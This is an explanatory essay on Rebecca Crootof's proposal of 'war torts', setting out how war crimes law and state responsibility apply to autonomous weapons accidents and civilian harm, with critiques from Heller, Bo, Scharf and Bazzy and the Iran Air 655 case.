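# Rebecca Crootof's war torts: state liability for autonomous weapons and for civilian harm in war

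## What war crimes law and state responsibility each require

Rebecca Crootof is a law professor at the University of Richmond who works on technology, international law and torts (civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue). Her law school faculty page, *Rebecca Crootof*, also lists a year at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as its first visiting scholar on ethical, legal and societal implications. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) argued that autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator, will eventually do something that looks like a war crime without any person being criminally guilty, and that the state that deploys the weapon should be held responsible. She called such a wrong a "war tort", then meaning a serious violation of the law of armed conflict that gives rise to state responsibility. In 2022 she widened the term to include civilian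 harm that doesn't violate that law.

The 2016 argument depends on a contrast between international criminal law, which punishes people, and the law of state responsibility, which obliges states to repair the damage they do by breaking international rules. Both apply only after somebody has broken a rule, which in war means a rule of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict.

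### Distinction and proportionality

IHL permits a good deal of killing, including of some civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has long acted as the guardian of this law, and its *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017) lists three basic rules for protecting civilians from attack: distinction, proportionality and precautions. These rules bind states under both custom and treaty, in civil wars and in wars between states.

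Under the principle of distinction, the parties to a conflict may attack only fighters and military objectives, and must at all times tell them apart from civilians and civilian objects. According to the ICRC's casebook, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Under the customary rule in Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck's *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (2012), nobody may launch an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage "anticipated". Both terms refer to the moment of decision, so lawyers ask what the attacker knew then or should have known from reasonable checks.

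Suppose an air force watches a supply bridge for a week, sees no civilian traffic, and bombs it at night. A bus drives onto the bridge as the bomb falls. The deaths are incidental civilian harm, and the attack was lawful. If the air force had seen a full bus cross at that hour every night, the attack might well have been unlawful, even with the same number of deaths.

What counts as excessive also changes with technology. Crootof points out that Britain and the United States bombed population centres as a strategy in the Second World War, whereas today any civilian death from a drone strike raises questions about the strike's legality. But the test still concerns the harm expected before an attack, and the passengers on the first bus have no claim under either body of law because nobody broke a rule. Crootof's later work starts from cases like theirs, whereas her 2016 article is about violations.

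### Intent, recklessness and negligence

A violation of IHL is a war crime only if it is serious and, normally, only if the person responsible acted wilfully. Crootof takes the meaning of "wilfully" from the ICRC's commentary on the 1977 Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, under which the term covers wrongful intent and recklessness. A reckless person accepts that a result may happen without being certain that it will. The definition excludes ordinary negligence, though a careless soldier may still face military discipline.

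Suppose an artillery officer's shells destroy a village. If he aimed at the village, he acted with intent. If he aimed at a nearby enemy battery, knowing his guns were so inaccurate that the shells might well hit the houses, he was reckless. If he misread his map, he was negligent and did not commit a war crime, no matter how many people died.

Several treaties include this requirement in particular crimes. The Third Geneva Convention of 1949, for instance, lists the "wilful killing" of prisoners of war among its grave breaches. When a treaty doesn't specify a mental element, international tribunals have often inferred one from the nature of the violation, and in those cases they have convicted only people who acted intentionally or recklessly.

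Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), allows the court to convict only a person who acted with "intent and knowledge", unless another provision sets a different standard. For a consequence such as deaths, the accused must either mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Crootof reads Article 30 as extending the wilfulness standard to all serious violations of IHL, but its wording sets a stricter test. The officer with the inaccurate guns accepted that his shells might hit the village, which is less than being aware that they would. If anything, the difference helps Crootof's argument, since a stricter test leaves more deaths for which the ICC can convict nobody.

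### Command responsibility

People who plan or order a war crime are directly liable for it, along with those who carry it out. A superior can also be liable for doing nothing, under the doctrine of command responsibility. It has four elements:

- A subordinate committed, or was about to commit, an offence that a prosecutor could charge.
- The superior had effective control over the subordinate, meaning a practical ability to prevent and punish. Formal rank alone does not suffice.
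- The superior knew of the crime or had reason to know of it. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2008 that this takes information alarming enough to justify further inquiry.
- The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish it.

The third element requires less than intent or recklessness, and lawyers disagree about how much less. Crootof cites Antonio Cassese, whose textbook
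puts the threshold at gross negligence, and Beatrice Bonafé, who denies that negligence is a basis for liability here at all. In 1946 the US Supreme Court let stand the conviction of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' crimes, although no direct evidence linked him to them. Crootof describes this as strict liability (liability regardless of care taken), an approach later tribunals have rejected. Whatever the threshold, the doctrine applies only if somebody else has committed a crime, which will matter when the "subordinate" is a machine.

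### The 2001 Articles

The rules for states come from the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that spent about fifty years on them. They are not a treaty, but Crootof notes that states and tribunals regularly cite them as a description of customary law. Article 2 of the text, in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), requires that the conduct be attributable to the state and that it breach one of the state's international obligations.

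A soldier's conduct is simple to attribute to the state because an army is an organ of the state. Under Article 7, his conduct is still attributed to the state even when he exceeds his authority or disobeys instructions. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) finds the same rule in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts" of members of its armed forces. The United States, which has not joined the Protocol, maintains that a state is not responsible for a soldier's "private" acts unless supervision or training was inadequate.

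Whether a breach requires fault depends on the rule. The International Law Commission's draft commentary, *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (July 2001), contrasts genocide, which by definition requires an intent to destroy a group, with obligations that a state can breach whatever its officials intended. The Articles contain no presumption either way. State responsibility is therefore not always strict liability. Whether an attack breached the proportionality rule, for example, depends on what the attacker should have expected, so Crootof has to argue for strict liability separately.

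A state has few excuses for violating IHL, and self-defence is not one of them. A state whose weapon malfunctioned might plead *force majeure*, meaning that an unforeseen event beyond its control made compliance materially impossible. But the plea fails if the state assumed the risk of that event, and fielding a weapon known to be unpredictable looks a lot like doing so.

A responsible state owes full reparation, in one or more of three forms. Restitution restores the situation that existed before the wrong. Compensation covers damage that can be valued in money, including lost profits. Satisfaction addresses any remaining injury through an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. Restitution is impossible for civilians who have been killed, so only compensation and satisfaction are available. The claimant is normally another state. Article 33 creates no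 rights for individuals, though it preserves any they may have from another source.

National legal systems separate crimes from civil wrongs, and torts from breaches of contract. The International Law Commission (2007) rejects both divisions for states in its final commentary, which describes a single general regime that applies whatever the origin of the obligation. The July draft even advises against the word "tort", because it may carry a special meaning in national law. A war tort in the 2016 sense is therefore Crootof's own label for something the Articles already cover, to which she adds a proposal to build institutions around it.

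The Commission accepts that a state may owe compensation for conduct that international law permits, as when it takes property for a public purpose, but such a duty has to come from a separate rule. The Articles contain no rule requiring compensation for the passengers on the bridge.

### Captain Wirz and the turn to prosecution

Under Article 58, a state's responsibility does not affect the responsibility of individuals, so both can be responsible for the same events. Crootof's example is Henry Wirz, a Confederate captain in the American Civil War, whom the Union tried in 1865 for mistreating and killing prisoners of war. Wirz argued that he had not caused the short rations, the overcrowding or the lack of clothing and shelter, and that he was only "the tool in the hands of my superiors". The court convicted him, and he was hanged.

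Crootof argues that if Wirz did his best with what he had, it was unjust to brand him a war criminal, and the Confederate States should have made reparations for the conditions in the camp. If he took sadistic pleasure in torturing and killing prisoners, he deserved punishment as a criminal. He could also have been guilty of his own cruelty while the Confederacy was responsible for the camp and for enabling him. Crootof does not dwell on the fact that the Confederacy had collapsed by the time of the trial, so no government was left to pay reparations, though Wirz could still be hanged.

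In Crootof's history, states were originally both the perpetrators and the victims of violations of the laws of war, and the guilty state owed the other reparations. Trials of individuals, such as that of the Scottish leader William Wallace in 1305, were exceptions. Individual liability gained acceptance in the nineteenth century, notably through the Lieber Code of 1863, the Union army's rules of war. After the First World War the Allies claimed a right to try the German Kaiser, but the Netherlands refused to hand him over. The Nuremberg trials after 1945 established the principle of individual liability, and more courts followed: tribunals for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and Rwanda in 1994, several mixed national and international courts, and the ICC in 2002.

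Crootof suggests that criminal law rose because it does things that other forms of liability cannot. Armies used to enforce the rules by retaliating in kind, but modern law forbids them to torture prisoners even if the enemy does. A criminal conviction expresses condemnation, whereas damages can look like a price for doing the same thing again. A state also cannot form an intent or be imprisoned. In her view, the rise of criminal law had the side effect of leading lawyers to treat prosecution as the only remedy and overlook state responsibility for violations of IHL.

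It is hard to dispute that the two sets of institutions developed unevenly. Crootof quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Hamilton, who says that the International Court of Justice and regional human rights courts can hear claims about a state's role in international crimes, but under serious legal and political limits. It is less clear that prosecution caused the neglect. Crootof also quotes Laurel Fletcher, another legal scholar, on how anxious states were to avoid any suggestion in the 2001 Articles that they could commit crimes. States this wary of being held responsible might have kept the institutions weak even if Nuremberg had never happened. The same reluctance would hinder any new liability regime, since these governments would have to agree to it.

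### Autonomous weapons in service

Crootof defines an autonomous weapon system as "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets" based on information it has gathered and constraints its makers programmed. The definition excludes most drones, which humans pilot remotely, as well as landmines and tripwire guns, which only react to a preset trigger. She admits that the line between automated and autonomous is hard to draw. She classifies weapons by what they can do, so a weapon that can choose its own targets is autonomous even if a person always watches it.

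By that test, such weapons were already in service in 2016. The US Navy's Aegis control system works with the Phalanx gun to defend ships against missiles and aircraft. In the last of its four modes, designed for when the crew is incapacitated, it identifies and engages threats on its own. At least thirty navies used it or a similar system. Israel's Harpy loiters in the air until it finds a radar that fits its programmed parameters, then tries to destroy it. The person who launches it does not know which radar that will be. Writers who said that autonomous weapons did not yet exist usually meant machines with human-level cognition or machines beyond human control, and Crootof agrees that nobody had fielded those. Her two main examples target missiles, aircraft and radars, and she concedes that armed forces kept most autonomous systems under human supervision. The examples show that autonomous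 weapons existed in 2016, but they are weaker evidence of how soon a machine would wipe out a village.

By July 2026, the journal Humanitarian Alternatives had described the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Lebanon as a testing ground for autonomous weapons, in its introduction to Zigane's *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* When a state's own forces use AI in combat, Zigane sees no doubt about attribution, because the forces are organs of the state. Attribution is harder when the state only supplies an armed group. The International Court of Justice requires the state to have had effective control over the violations themselves, which is difficult to prove when the targeting software is opaque. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only overall control of the group.

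## Why an autonomous weapon's accident may leave no one guilty

Crootof derives what she calls the accountability gap from a few premises. Complex machines have accidents, and some accidents with autonomous weapons will be serious violations of IHL. In some of those, nobody will have acted intentionally or recklessly, so no court can convict anybody. Since the institutions for holding states responsible are weak, nobody is then held legally responsible for the harm. Each premise has critics, though few of them were writing about Crootof.

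### Normal accidents

According to "normal accident" theory, systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have accidents. The parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody planned for, and tight coupling lets a fault spread too fast for anyone to step in. Crootof takes the theory from a 2016 report on autonomous weapons by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Her examples include the meltdowns at Three Mile Island and Fukushima and the loss of two space shuttles, all in industries that took safety seriously.

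Autonomous weapons fit the description well. Teams write millions of lines of software for them, and no member knows the whole program. If the weapon uses a neural network, even its designers may be unable to explain what it did. No one can test it in every situation it might encounter. People can also misread a machine that works as built. In 2009 the pilots of Air France Flight 447 could have recovered from a stall, but the stall alarm went quiet once the stall exceeded the alarm's parameters, and sounded again whenever the pilot acted correctly. He panicked, and all 228 people on board died. In war, operators also have less information and less time, and an enemy is trying to make things go wrong.

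The theory gives reason to expect disasters eventually, but little basis for estimating how often. Crootof grants that armed forces have never had much use for weapons they can't control. The South Korean maker of the Super aEgis II, a stationary gun robot, designed it to fire by itself, then added two levels of human oversight because customers asked for them. If buyers keep asking for such oversight, disasters may be rare.

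Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor in Copenhagen who advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, argues that autonomous weapons will sooner or later comply with IHL better than people ever have, because bias, fear and exhaustion badly distort human decisions in combat (Heller, 2023). In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) accepts that their errors will be unpredictable, but answers that soldiers and ordinary weapons make errors too. He would allow an autonomous weapon only where the state using it can show that it complies at least as well as soldiers would in that kind of fighting. He thinks autonomous weapons may meet that standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities.

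Crootof could accept all of this. She also thinks autonomous weapons may prove more humane than soldiers, which is one reason she does not want to ban them. Her argument depends only on occasional disasters, and Heller does not predict that they will never happen.

It is less certain that a machine which attacks civilians by mistake has violated IHL, as Crootof assumes. The law judges an attack largely by what the attacker knew or should have known, and a machine knows nothing in the legal sense. If a court looked instead at the people who launched the weapon, and they had good reason to expect it to attack only warships, the court might treat the deaths as a lawful accident. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo's 2025 reply to Heller on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), cites a related doubt from the legal scholar Paola Gaeta, who thinks it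 unclear whether an attack caused by a system failure is the commander's act at all. These doubts affect both Crootof's diagnosis and her remedy, because a war tort in the 2016 sense requires a violation, and without one the state would owe nothing either.

### The torpedo and the cruise ship

Crootof imagines a marine weapon, armed with torpedoes, that patrols a preset region and attacks anything it identifies as an enemy warship. In her example, it sinks a cruise ship, killing everyone aboard. Russia and China already use a similar weapon, the PMK-2, a mine that releases a torpedo when a ship passes. Crootof also mentions Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, shot down over Ukraine in 2014 with 298 people on board, and asks who could have been held accountable if an autonomous weapon had fired the missile.

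She goes through the possible defendants in general terms, but her tests are easy to apply to the ship:

- **The deployer**, who releases the weapon, is guilty if she wanted it to sink liners. She is also guilty if she released it in a busy shipping lane knowing that it couldn't tell a liner from a warship. She is not guilty if the patrol area looked suitable and the weapon had passed its tests.
- **The commander** is guilty if he ordered a use like that, or if he saw the attack coming, could have stopped it and let it happen. If the first he hears of the liner is the explosion, he has done neither.
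- **The programmer** is guilty if he wrote the software to attack civilian ships. An undetected bug does not make him a war criminal.
- **The manufacturer's staff** are guilty if they wilfully contributed to the crime, for instance by delivering a model they knew would attack liners. The company itself is out of reach, since international criminal tribunals generally try only human beings.

Crootof calls the versions with a guilty person the easy cases. In the hard case, the ship sinks and no one is guilty, whether a court treats the weapon as a tool or as a soldier who has gone rogue. A person who uses a tool is guilty only if they intended the harm or foresaw that it was reasonably likely, and a superior is guilty only if they ordered or contributed to the rogue soldier's act.

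As for the weapon itself, Crootof doesn't think the robots of 2016 could act intentionally or recklessly, and the usual reasons for punishment, such as deterrence and rehabilitation, apply poorly to machines. She notes that the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy disagrees and would hold robots criminally liable in much the same way as corporations.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, raises the practical problem that operators and programmers would blame each other. Crootof gives this little weight because courts resolve such disputes all the time. In her hard case, there would be no one to convict even if the facts were clear.

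How often the hard case arises depends on how much risk makes a person reckless. Crootof's first premise is that accidents are inevitable. If so, every officer who deploys an autonomous weapon accepts that it may one day kill civilians. On a literal reading of the definition, all of them would be reckless, and her hard case would never arise. She avoids this by asking whether the deployer foresaw a "reasonable likelihood" of civilian harm, which is sensible, since every artillery officer knows that a few shells go astray. An officer is surely reckless if her torpedo misidentifies one ship in ten and hardly reckless if it misidentifies one in a million, but nobody has fixed the threshold in between. Courts have had no occasion to do so because, as Bo notes, nobody has yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

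### A subordinate that cannot commit a crime

Crootof, relying heavily on Human Rights Watch, argues that command responsibility doesn't solve the problem, even though it doesn't require the commander to have intended the crime. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine that can't act wilfully can't commit one.

It is also doubtful that a commander has effective control over an autonomous weapon. She can't punish it, and she can't call off an attack that is over before she can react. To be guilty, she must also have had alarming information about the risk, and it is hard to say what would count. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's mistake would put a commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot with the same software. Crootof adds that knowing a weapon might act unpredictably can't be enough, because by that standard commanders would always be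 on notice that their human soldiers might commit crimes.

The decisive obstacle is the lack of a crime. A navy could partly address control and notice by fitting an abort command, or by withdrawing every weapon of a type after one false identification, but the machine would still have no guilty mind. For the same reason, Crootof doubts that the popular proposal to require "meaningful human control" over every weapon would solve the problem. It would show who was in charge of the torpedo, but that person might have been well trained and well informed and have used a thoroughly tested weapon.

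Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, think judges could adapt the doctrine of command responsibility without a new treaty. They propose treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train soldiers would become a duty to design and test the system properly, and the duty to intervene would become a duty to monitor and override it. Discipline would fall on the responsible humans. They would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, each with authority over a different part of the system.

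Scharf and Bazzy write about software that recommends targets for people to approve, and they do not cite Crootof. Their main example is Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza. According to press reports they cite, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as possible militants with an error rate of up to ten per cent, and analysts often spent about twenty seconds on each. If commanders knew that error rate and approved the procedure anyway, there is a good argument that they were reckless. That would be one of Crootof's easy cases, at least under her reading of the mental element.

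The proposal offers less in the hard case. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI cannot form intent, so their digital subordinate has committed no crime that its commander could have prevented. A judge could drop the requirement that the subordinate commit a crime, but would then be creating a new offence, which is how Crootof describes such reforms.

Their other proposal, "digital co-perpetrators", has a similar weakness. It relies on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader who supplied weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The court convicted him as an accessory for knowingly contributing to a group's crimes. Scharf and Bazzy would likewise hold a developer or commander liable for knowingly contributing to a dangerous AI system. But Katanga knew he was helping people who meant to commit crimes. The court convicted him under a provision that covers help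 to a "group of persons acting with a common purpose", and a torpedo system has no purpose that its programmer could know about.

Scharf and Bazzy also reject strict criminal liability for individuals, arguing that it would remove the fault requirement from crimes of great moral seriousness and require states to amend the ICC's statute. Crootof opposes it too, and their objection does not apply to her proposal that states should pay.

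### The case against punishing negligence

Crootof thinks many of the proposed reforms would in effect make negligence a war crime. One is "procurement responsibility", which she found in a manuscript by Geoffrey Corn, a scholar of military law. It would hold the military or civilian officials who acquire a weapon responsible for "objectively foreseeable failures" in the process of reviewing and validating it. The idea is attractive because the officials who buy the torpedo have months to ask whether anyone tested it on cruise ships, whereas the deployer may have minutes. Corn doesn't use the word negligence, but Crootof is right that this is his standard, because an objectively foreseeable failure is one that a reasonable official would have foreseen, whether or not this one did.

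Crootof gives four reasons for resisting a war crime of negligence. One comes from the legal scholar John Coffee, who wrote that tort law "prices, while criminal law prohibits". A negligence rule in tort compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and tolerates accidents that would cost too much to avoid. No number of massacres is acceptable on those grounds. Coffee's distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that criminal law must leave carelessness alone. Crootof notes that many states punish people who kill through negligence. Such laws prohibit dangerous carelessness while permitting the activity itself, and a war crime of negligence could do the same for autonomous weapons.

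She also warns that if negligence were enough for a war crime, "every commander would be a war criminal", because deadly accidents are common in war. She cites the legal historian John Fabian Witt on the hundreds of claims from Iraq and Afghanistan between January 2005 and June 2006, over checkpoint shootings, car crashes, weapons that went off by accident and warning shots that hit someone. Prosecutors could not pursue every case, so the cases they did bring would look political, and international criminal law would lose authority.

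This is an exaggeration, and Crootof's own footnotes contain some of the evidence against it. Under the laws of Azerbaijan and the Netherlands, a person can commit a war crime negligently, and she doesn't suggest that either country has had to treat all its commanders as criminals. In 1979 an American military court suggested that armed forces have a special need to punish killing by simple negligence, because careless acts are so dangerous in the military. Her older precedent is weaker. In 1921 a German court in Leipzig convicted an officer of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on what he wrongly took for an order to kill enemy wounded, but as Crootof says, a court today would probably find that he acted intentionally.

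An offence limited to gross negligence would also avoid most of the flood of prosecutions. Crootof distinguishes simple negligence, where a person is unaware of the risk, from gross negligence, where she is aware of it but believes her precautions will prevent the harm. An officer who knows that the torpedo once mistook a ferry for a frigate, and trusts a software patch without having it tested, is grossly negligent. A soldier who crashes a lorry because he didn't see the bend is at most simply negligent. Crootof's objection still applies to the label "war criminal", which is severe and loses force if courts apply it to this officer as well as to people who massacre prisoners. National courts can instead convict her of a lesser offence.

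Crootof's third reason is that a rule punishing carelessness with autonomous weapons would spread to other weapons. It is hard to justify prosecuting an officer for carelessness with an autonomous torpedo but not for equal carelessness with an ordinary one that kills as many people. She is probably right about the pressure for consistency. But if negligent killing in war deserves punishment, extending the rule to all weapons would be an improvement. This argument therefore depends on the one about turning every commander into a criminal.

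The last reason is moral. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does, and Crootof agrees that it would be unjust to convict people for its "independent and unpredictable actions". That is persuasive for someone who took every reasonable care, but that person wouldn't be guilty of negligence anyway. The official who never asked about cruise ships would be, and she has done something wrong. Crootof's hard case covers both of them, because it requires only that nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Making negligence a crime would therefore close part of the gap, but nobody would be guilty of an accident in which everyone was careful, and normal accident theory suggests that there will always be some accidents of this kind.

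### Heller and Bo on mistakes in war

Heller also responds to the idea of an accountability gap in his 2023 article, in passages that Bo quotes. He says that a normally reliable cruise missile will eventually malfunction and kill civilians, and that the soldier who fired it is not a criminal if he had no reason to suspect a fault. Nor is a soldier who destroys a vehicle that he genuinely believes to be an enemy tank. On this view, the law already tolerates such gaps, and the one that autonomous weapons create is a worry only if it is "larger" than the one that exists with human soldiers.

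This undercuts Crootof's claim that autonomous weapons challenge international criminal law's basic presumption that serious violations will not occur without wilful human action. Missiles had been going astray for decades. It does less damage to her case for a remedy, because the age of the gap does not help the families of the people on the cruise ship.

Heller's test can also conflict with his hopes for the technology. Suppose human crews sink ten civilian ships, six deliberately and four by mistake, while machines on the same patrols would sink five, all by accident. Using the machines halves the number of ships lost, but the number for which nobody is guilty rises from four to five. Someone who cares mainly about saving lives, as Heller does, would still choose the machines. Crootof could choose them too, and ask who compensates the victims of the five accidents.

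Bo agrees with Heller that a gap already exists, but not that it is inevitable. She also objects to comparing human errors with machine errors, because the two are hard to separate in practice. Armed forces mostly use AI in teams with people. Programmers choose the categories, workers label the training data, and the system's output then shapes what an officer believes she is looking at. In the cruise ship example, the failures might be a data set with few pictures of liners at night, a rushed test and a tired supervisor who trusts the screen, each of them minor and each helping to cause the next. Bo warns that courts may blame whoever was closest to the accident. Studies of aviation accidents have found that responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

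Bo expects criminal law to focus more on omissions, such as a failure to supervise, and on which risks a person could have foreseen. That would make some of Crootof's hard cases easy, but not all of them. Courts applying a foreseeability test would still acquit people who could not have foreseen the harm, and Bo concedes that causation may be impossible to establish for some opaque systems. Of Crootof's work, she cites only the 2022 article, in support of her own view that errors compound each other. Heller's 2025 rejoinder to Bo doesn't return to the accountability gap or mention Crootof.

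### From the gap to a ban

Human Rights Watch identifies much the same accountability gap and concludes that states should ban fully autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Crootof responds to its report in an article published a year later. Human Rights Watch argues that international law requires personal accountability, both to deter future crimes and to give victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned, and that compensation without fault does neither. It also argues that limits on where armies may use the weapons would fail, because armies used cluster munitions in populated areas after their governments had defended the munitions as suitable for empty deserts.

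The legal part of this argument is weaker than it looks. The duty to prosecute under the Geneva Conventions applies to grave breaches, and the report's own example is wilfully targeting civilians. In the hard case nobody has wilfully targeted civilians, so a state that prosecutes no one has not broken the duty. Crootof adds that a weapon's legality has never depended on whether somebody can be punished for what it does. She also thinks a ban is unlikely. By April 2016 only fourteen governments had called for one, and she dismisses them as "hardly military or technological powerhouses", although they include Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons.

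The complaint about deterrence is harder to dismiss, because a government that only has to pay compensation for its accidents may decide that they are worth the money. But Human Rights Watch accepts that state responsibility can lead a state to change its conduct, and that responsibility would be relatively easy to assign to the state that used the weapon. It sets state responsibility aside because it wants individuals to be held responsible for the deaths.

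## The 2016 proposal for strict state liability

Crootof builds her proposal on state responsibility, which Human Rights Watch sets aside. In 2016 she defined a war tort as a serious violation of IHL that gives rise to state responsibility. It is the counterpart of a war crime, and one act can be both, just as a punch can be both a crime and a tort in national law. If a captain sends out a torpedo system to sink cruise ships, she commits a war crime and her state commits a war tort. If the system sinks a liner because of a bug that nobody knew about, nobody has committed a war crime, but on Crootof's view the state still owes reparation.

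Crootof wants a separate name, "war torts," because people now call almost any civilian death in war a "war crime", which suggests that every serious violation has a guilty person behind it. Her model is the Industrial Revolution, when machines began to injure many people whom nobody had meant to hurt, and modern tort law developed in response. She hopes liability will make states more careful, clarify which violations call for reparation and, perhaps most importantly in her view, compensate victims.

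### Why the state should pay, and without proof of fault

Lawmakers could instead make the officer or the programmer pay damages. Crootof prefers to hold the state liable because it controls the design and use of its weapons and so can do the most to prevent accidents. The state also has enough money to compensate many families, unlike an individual officer. She expects state liability to discourage overuse better than individual liability would, because governments decide how many autonomous weapons to buy and where to send them. In a footnote, she describes the state as a stand-in for the designers, manufacturers, programmers and deployers together, so a victim need not find out which of them made the mistake.

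She also wants liability to be strict, meaning that the state pays no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, the families would have to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this failure sank the ship. Crootof thinks this would be nearly impossible with a weapon whose behaviour its makers can't fully predict. She borrows the reasoning of product liability cases, where courts make manufacturers pay for defective products without proof of carelessness, partly because manufacturers can anticipate hazards that the public cannot.

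Difficulty of proof is a weaker reason for strict liability than Crootof suggests. Courts can also presume negligence from the accident and let the defendant rebut it, a doctrine she mentions in another footnote. The navy has the test records and software logs, so a tribunal could require it to prove that it took care. The families would then lose only if the navy had been careful.

Her argument from dangerous activities covers that case too. Common law courts have long imposed strict liability for activities that remain dangerous however much care people take, and for keeping animals with dangerous tendencies. An autonomous weapon is built to kill and selects its own targets, so it will sometimes select the wrong ones. Crootof calls its use "ultra-hazardous" and argues that the state should bear the full cost, because only the state can reduce the risk. In 1977 an American court listed six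 factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and she thinks at least five of them apply.

Crootof argues that autonomous weapons justify a special rule, even though artillery is also very dangerous, because they both act independently, unlike other weapons, and are meant to kill people, unlike other robots. When an ordinary weapon malfunctions and causes a serious violation, she thinks a negligence standard may be more appropriate.

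Crootof allows the state one defence, which she calls contributory negligence. The state can use it to the extent that a victim is responsible for his own injury, but it must prove that he knowingly assumed an unreasonable risk. If a yachtsman heard a warning about a torpedo zone and sailed in to take photographs, his claim would probably shrink or fail. A fisherman who never heard the warning would keep his claim, and arguably so would one who heard it but had nowhere else to fish. Without the requirement to prove a knowing and unreasonable risk, a navy could avoid most of its liability by declaring a huge area of sea a danger zone.

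### The price of a patrol

Strict liability also affects how often a state uses an autonomous weapon. Under a negligence rule, for example, a state that patrols carefully with the weapon pays nothing for the harm it causes, even if it had little reason to patrol. Under strict liability, each additional patrol increases the compensation the state can expect to pay. Crootof takes this point from the economic analysis of tort law and gives no figures.

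Suppose a patrol by an autonomous torpedo system is worth 100 to a state. Without special care, the expected harm to civilians is 150. Care costs 10 and reduces the expected harm by 40, to 110, so a state that omits it is negligent.

| The state's choice | Result under negligence | Result under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol without care | 100 − 150 = −50 | 100 − 150 = −50 |
| Patrol with care | 100 − 10 = 90 | 100 − 10 − 110 = −20 |
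| No patrol | 0 | 0 |

Both rules give the state a reason to take care if it patrols. A careful state gains 90 under negligence, so it sends the patrol, and the civilians bear the expected harm of 110. It would lose 20 under strict liability because it would have to pay for that harm, so it keeps the weapon in port. If the patrol were worth 150, the state would send it under either rule, but only strict liability would compensate the victims.

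The result changes if the state can send a crewed ship instead. Suppose the crewed patrol is worth 80 and has an expected harm to civilians of 130 even when the crew takes every reasonable care. Under Crootof's scheme the crewed ship might remain subject to the negligence rule, so a careful state would not pay for that harm. It would gain 80 by sending the crew and lose 20 by sending the machine, so it would send the crew, and expected harm would rise from 110 to 130. If autonomous weapons prove more humane than soldiers, as Crootof thinks they may, holding states liable for faultless accidents only when machines cause them could lead to more deaths. The natural correction is to apply the same rule to all weapons.

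The figures in the table also depend on the state paying for all of the harm. If compensation covered only half, the careful patrol would be worth 35 to the state even under strict liability, so the state would go ahead with it. Actual payments have been small. According to a press report that Crootof cites, the United States paid about $32 million between 2001 and the spring of 2007 to civilians injured in Afghanistan and Iraq and to the families of those killed.

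States also probably don't respond to costs as firms do. Damages reduce a company's profit, and its managers answer to owners who care about profit. A government pays with taxpayers' money, perhaps years later and from a different ministry's budget, and the officers who chose the weapon may never notice. A government also can't easily put a monetary value on a patrol, and if it fears losing a war, it will pay almost anything. A state's wealth makes it a good source of compensation, but also makes the payments easier for it to ignore.

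Still, liability might influence a government in other ways. A public judgment could embarrass ministers and prompt questions in parliament, and a rule that took the money from the navy's own budget would give admirals a reason to care. Crootof does not work out such details. She needs them to support her hope that liability will reduce the number of accidents, though not to justify compensating victims.

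### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran–Iraq War, the American warship USS Vincennes was patrolling the Strait of Hormuz with the then-new Aegis system. The ship took fire from gunboats and chased them into Iranian waters. In Crootof's account, Aegis mislabelled a passenger jet as an F-14 fighter, and the crew authorised the system to fire despite data suggesting that the plane was no threat. All 290 people on board the plane died, including 66 children.

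The United States soon offered to compensate the families. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction, then agreed in 1996 to pay the families $61.8 million. It never admitted fault, and the navy never publicly punished anyone.

Crootof infers that states may object more to moral blame than to paying. Iran had accused the United States of a "criminal act" and a "massacre", and she thinks the United States was refusing to accept these accusations. She compares the "War Guilt Clause" of the Treaty of Versailles, which Germans regarded as a national humiliation. She thinks they would have found it less humiliating if it had clearly assigned liability without guilt. States might welcome being able to accept responsibility for a war tort, in the 2016 sense, without confessing to a crime.

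The Flight 655 settlement shows that a powerful state will sometimes pay a large sum while denying fault, but it is much weaker evidence that such a state would accept a duty to pay. The United States agreed on the amount with Iran eight years after the event and kept the court from ruling on the merits. A tribunal for war torts in the 2016 sense would have to find a serious violation of IHL, which is close to the admission that the United States avoided. Flight 655 is also not an example of Crootof's hard case, because Aegis was in a semiautonomous mode and people approved the shot.

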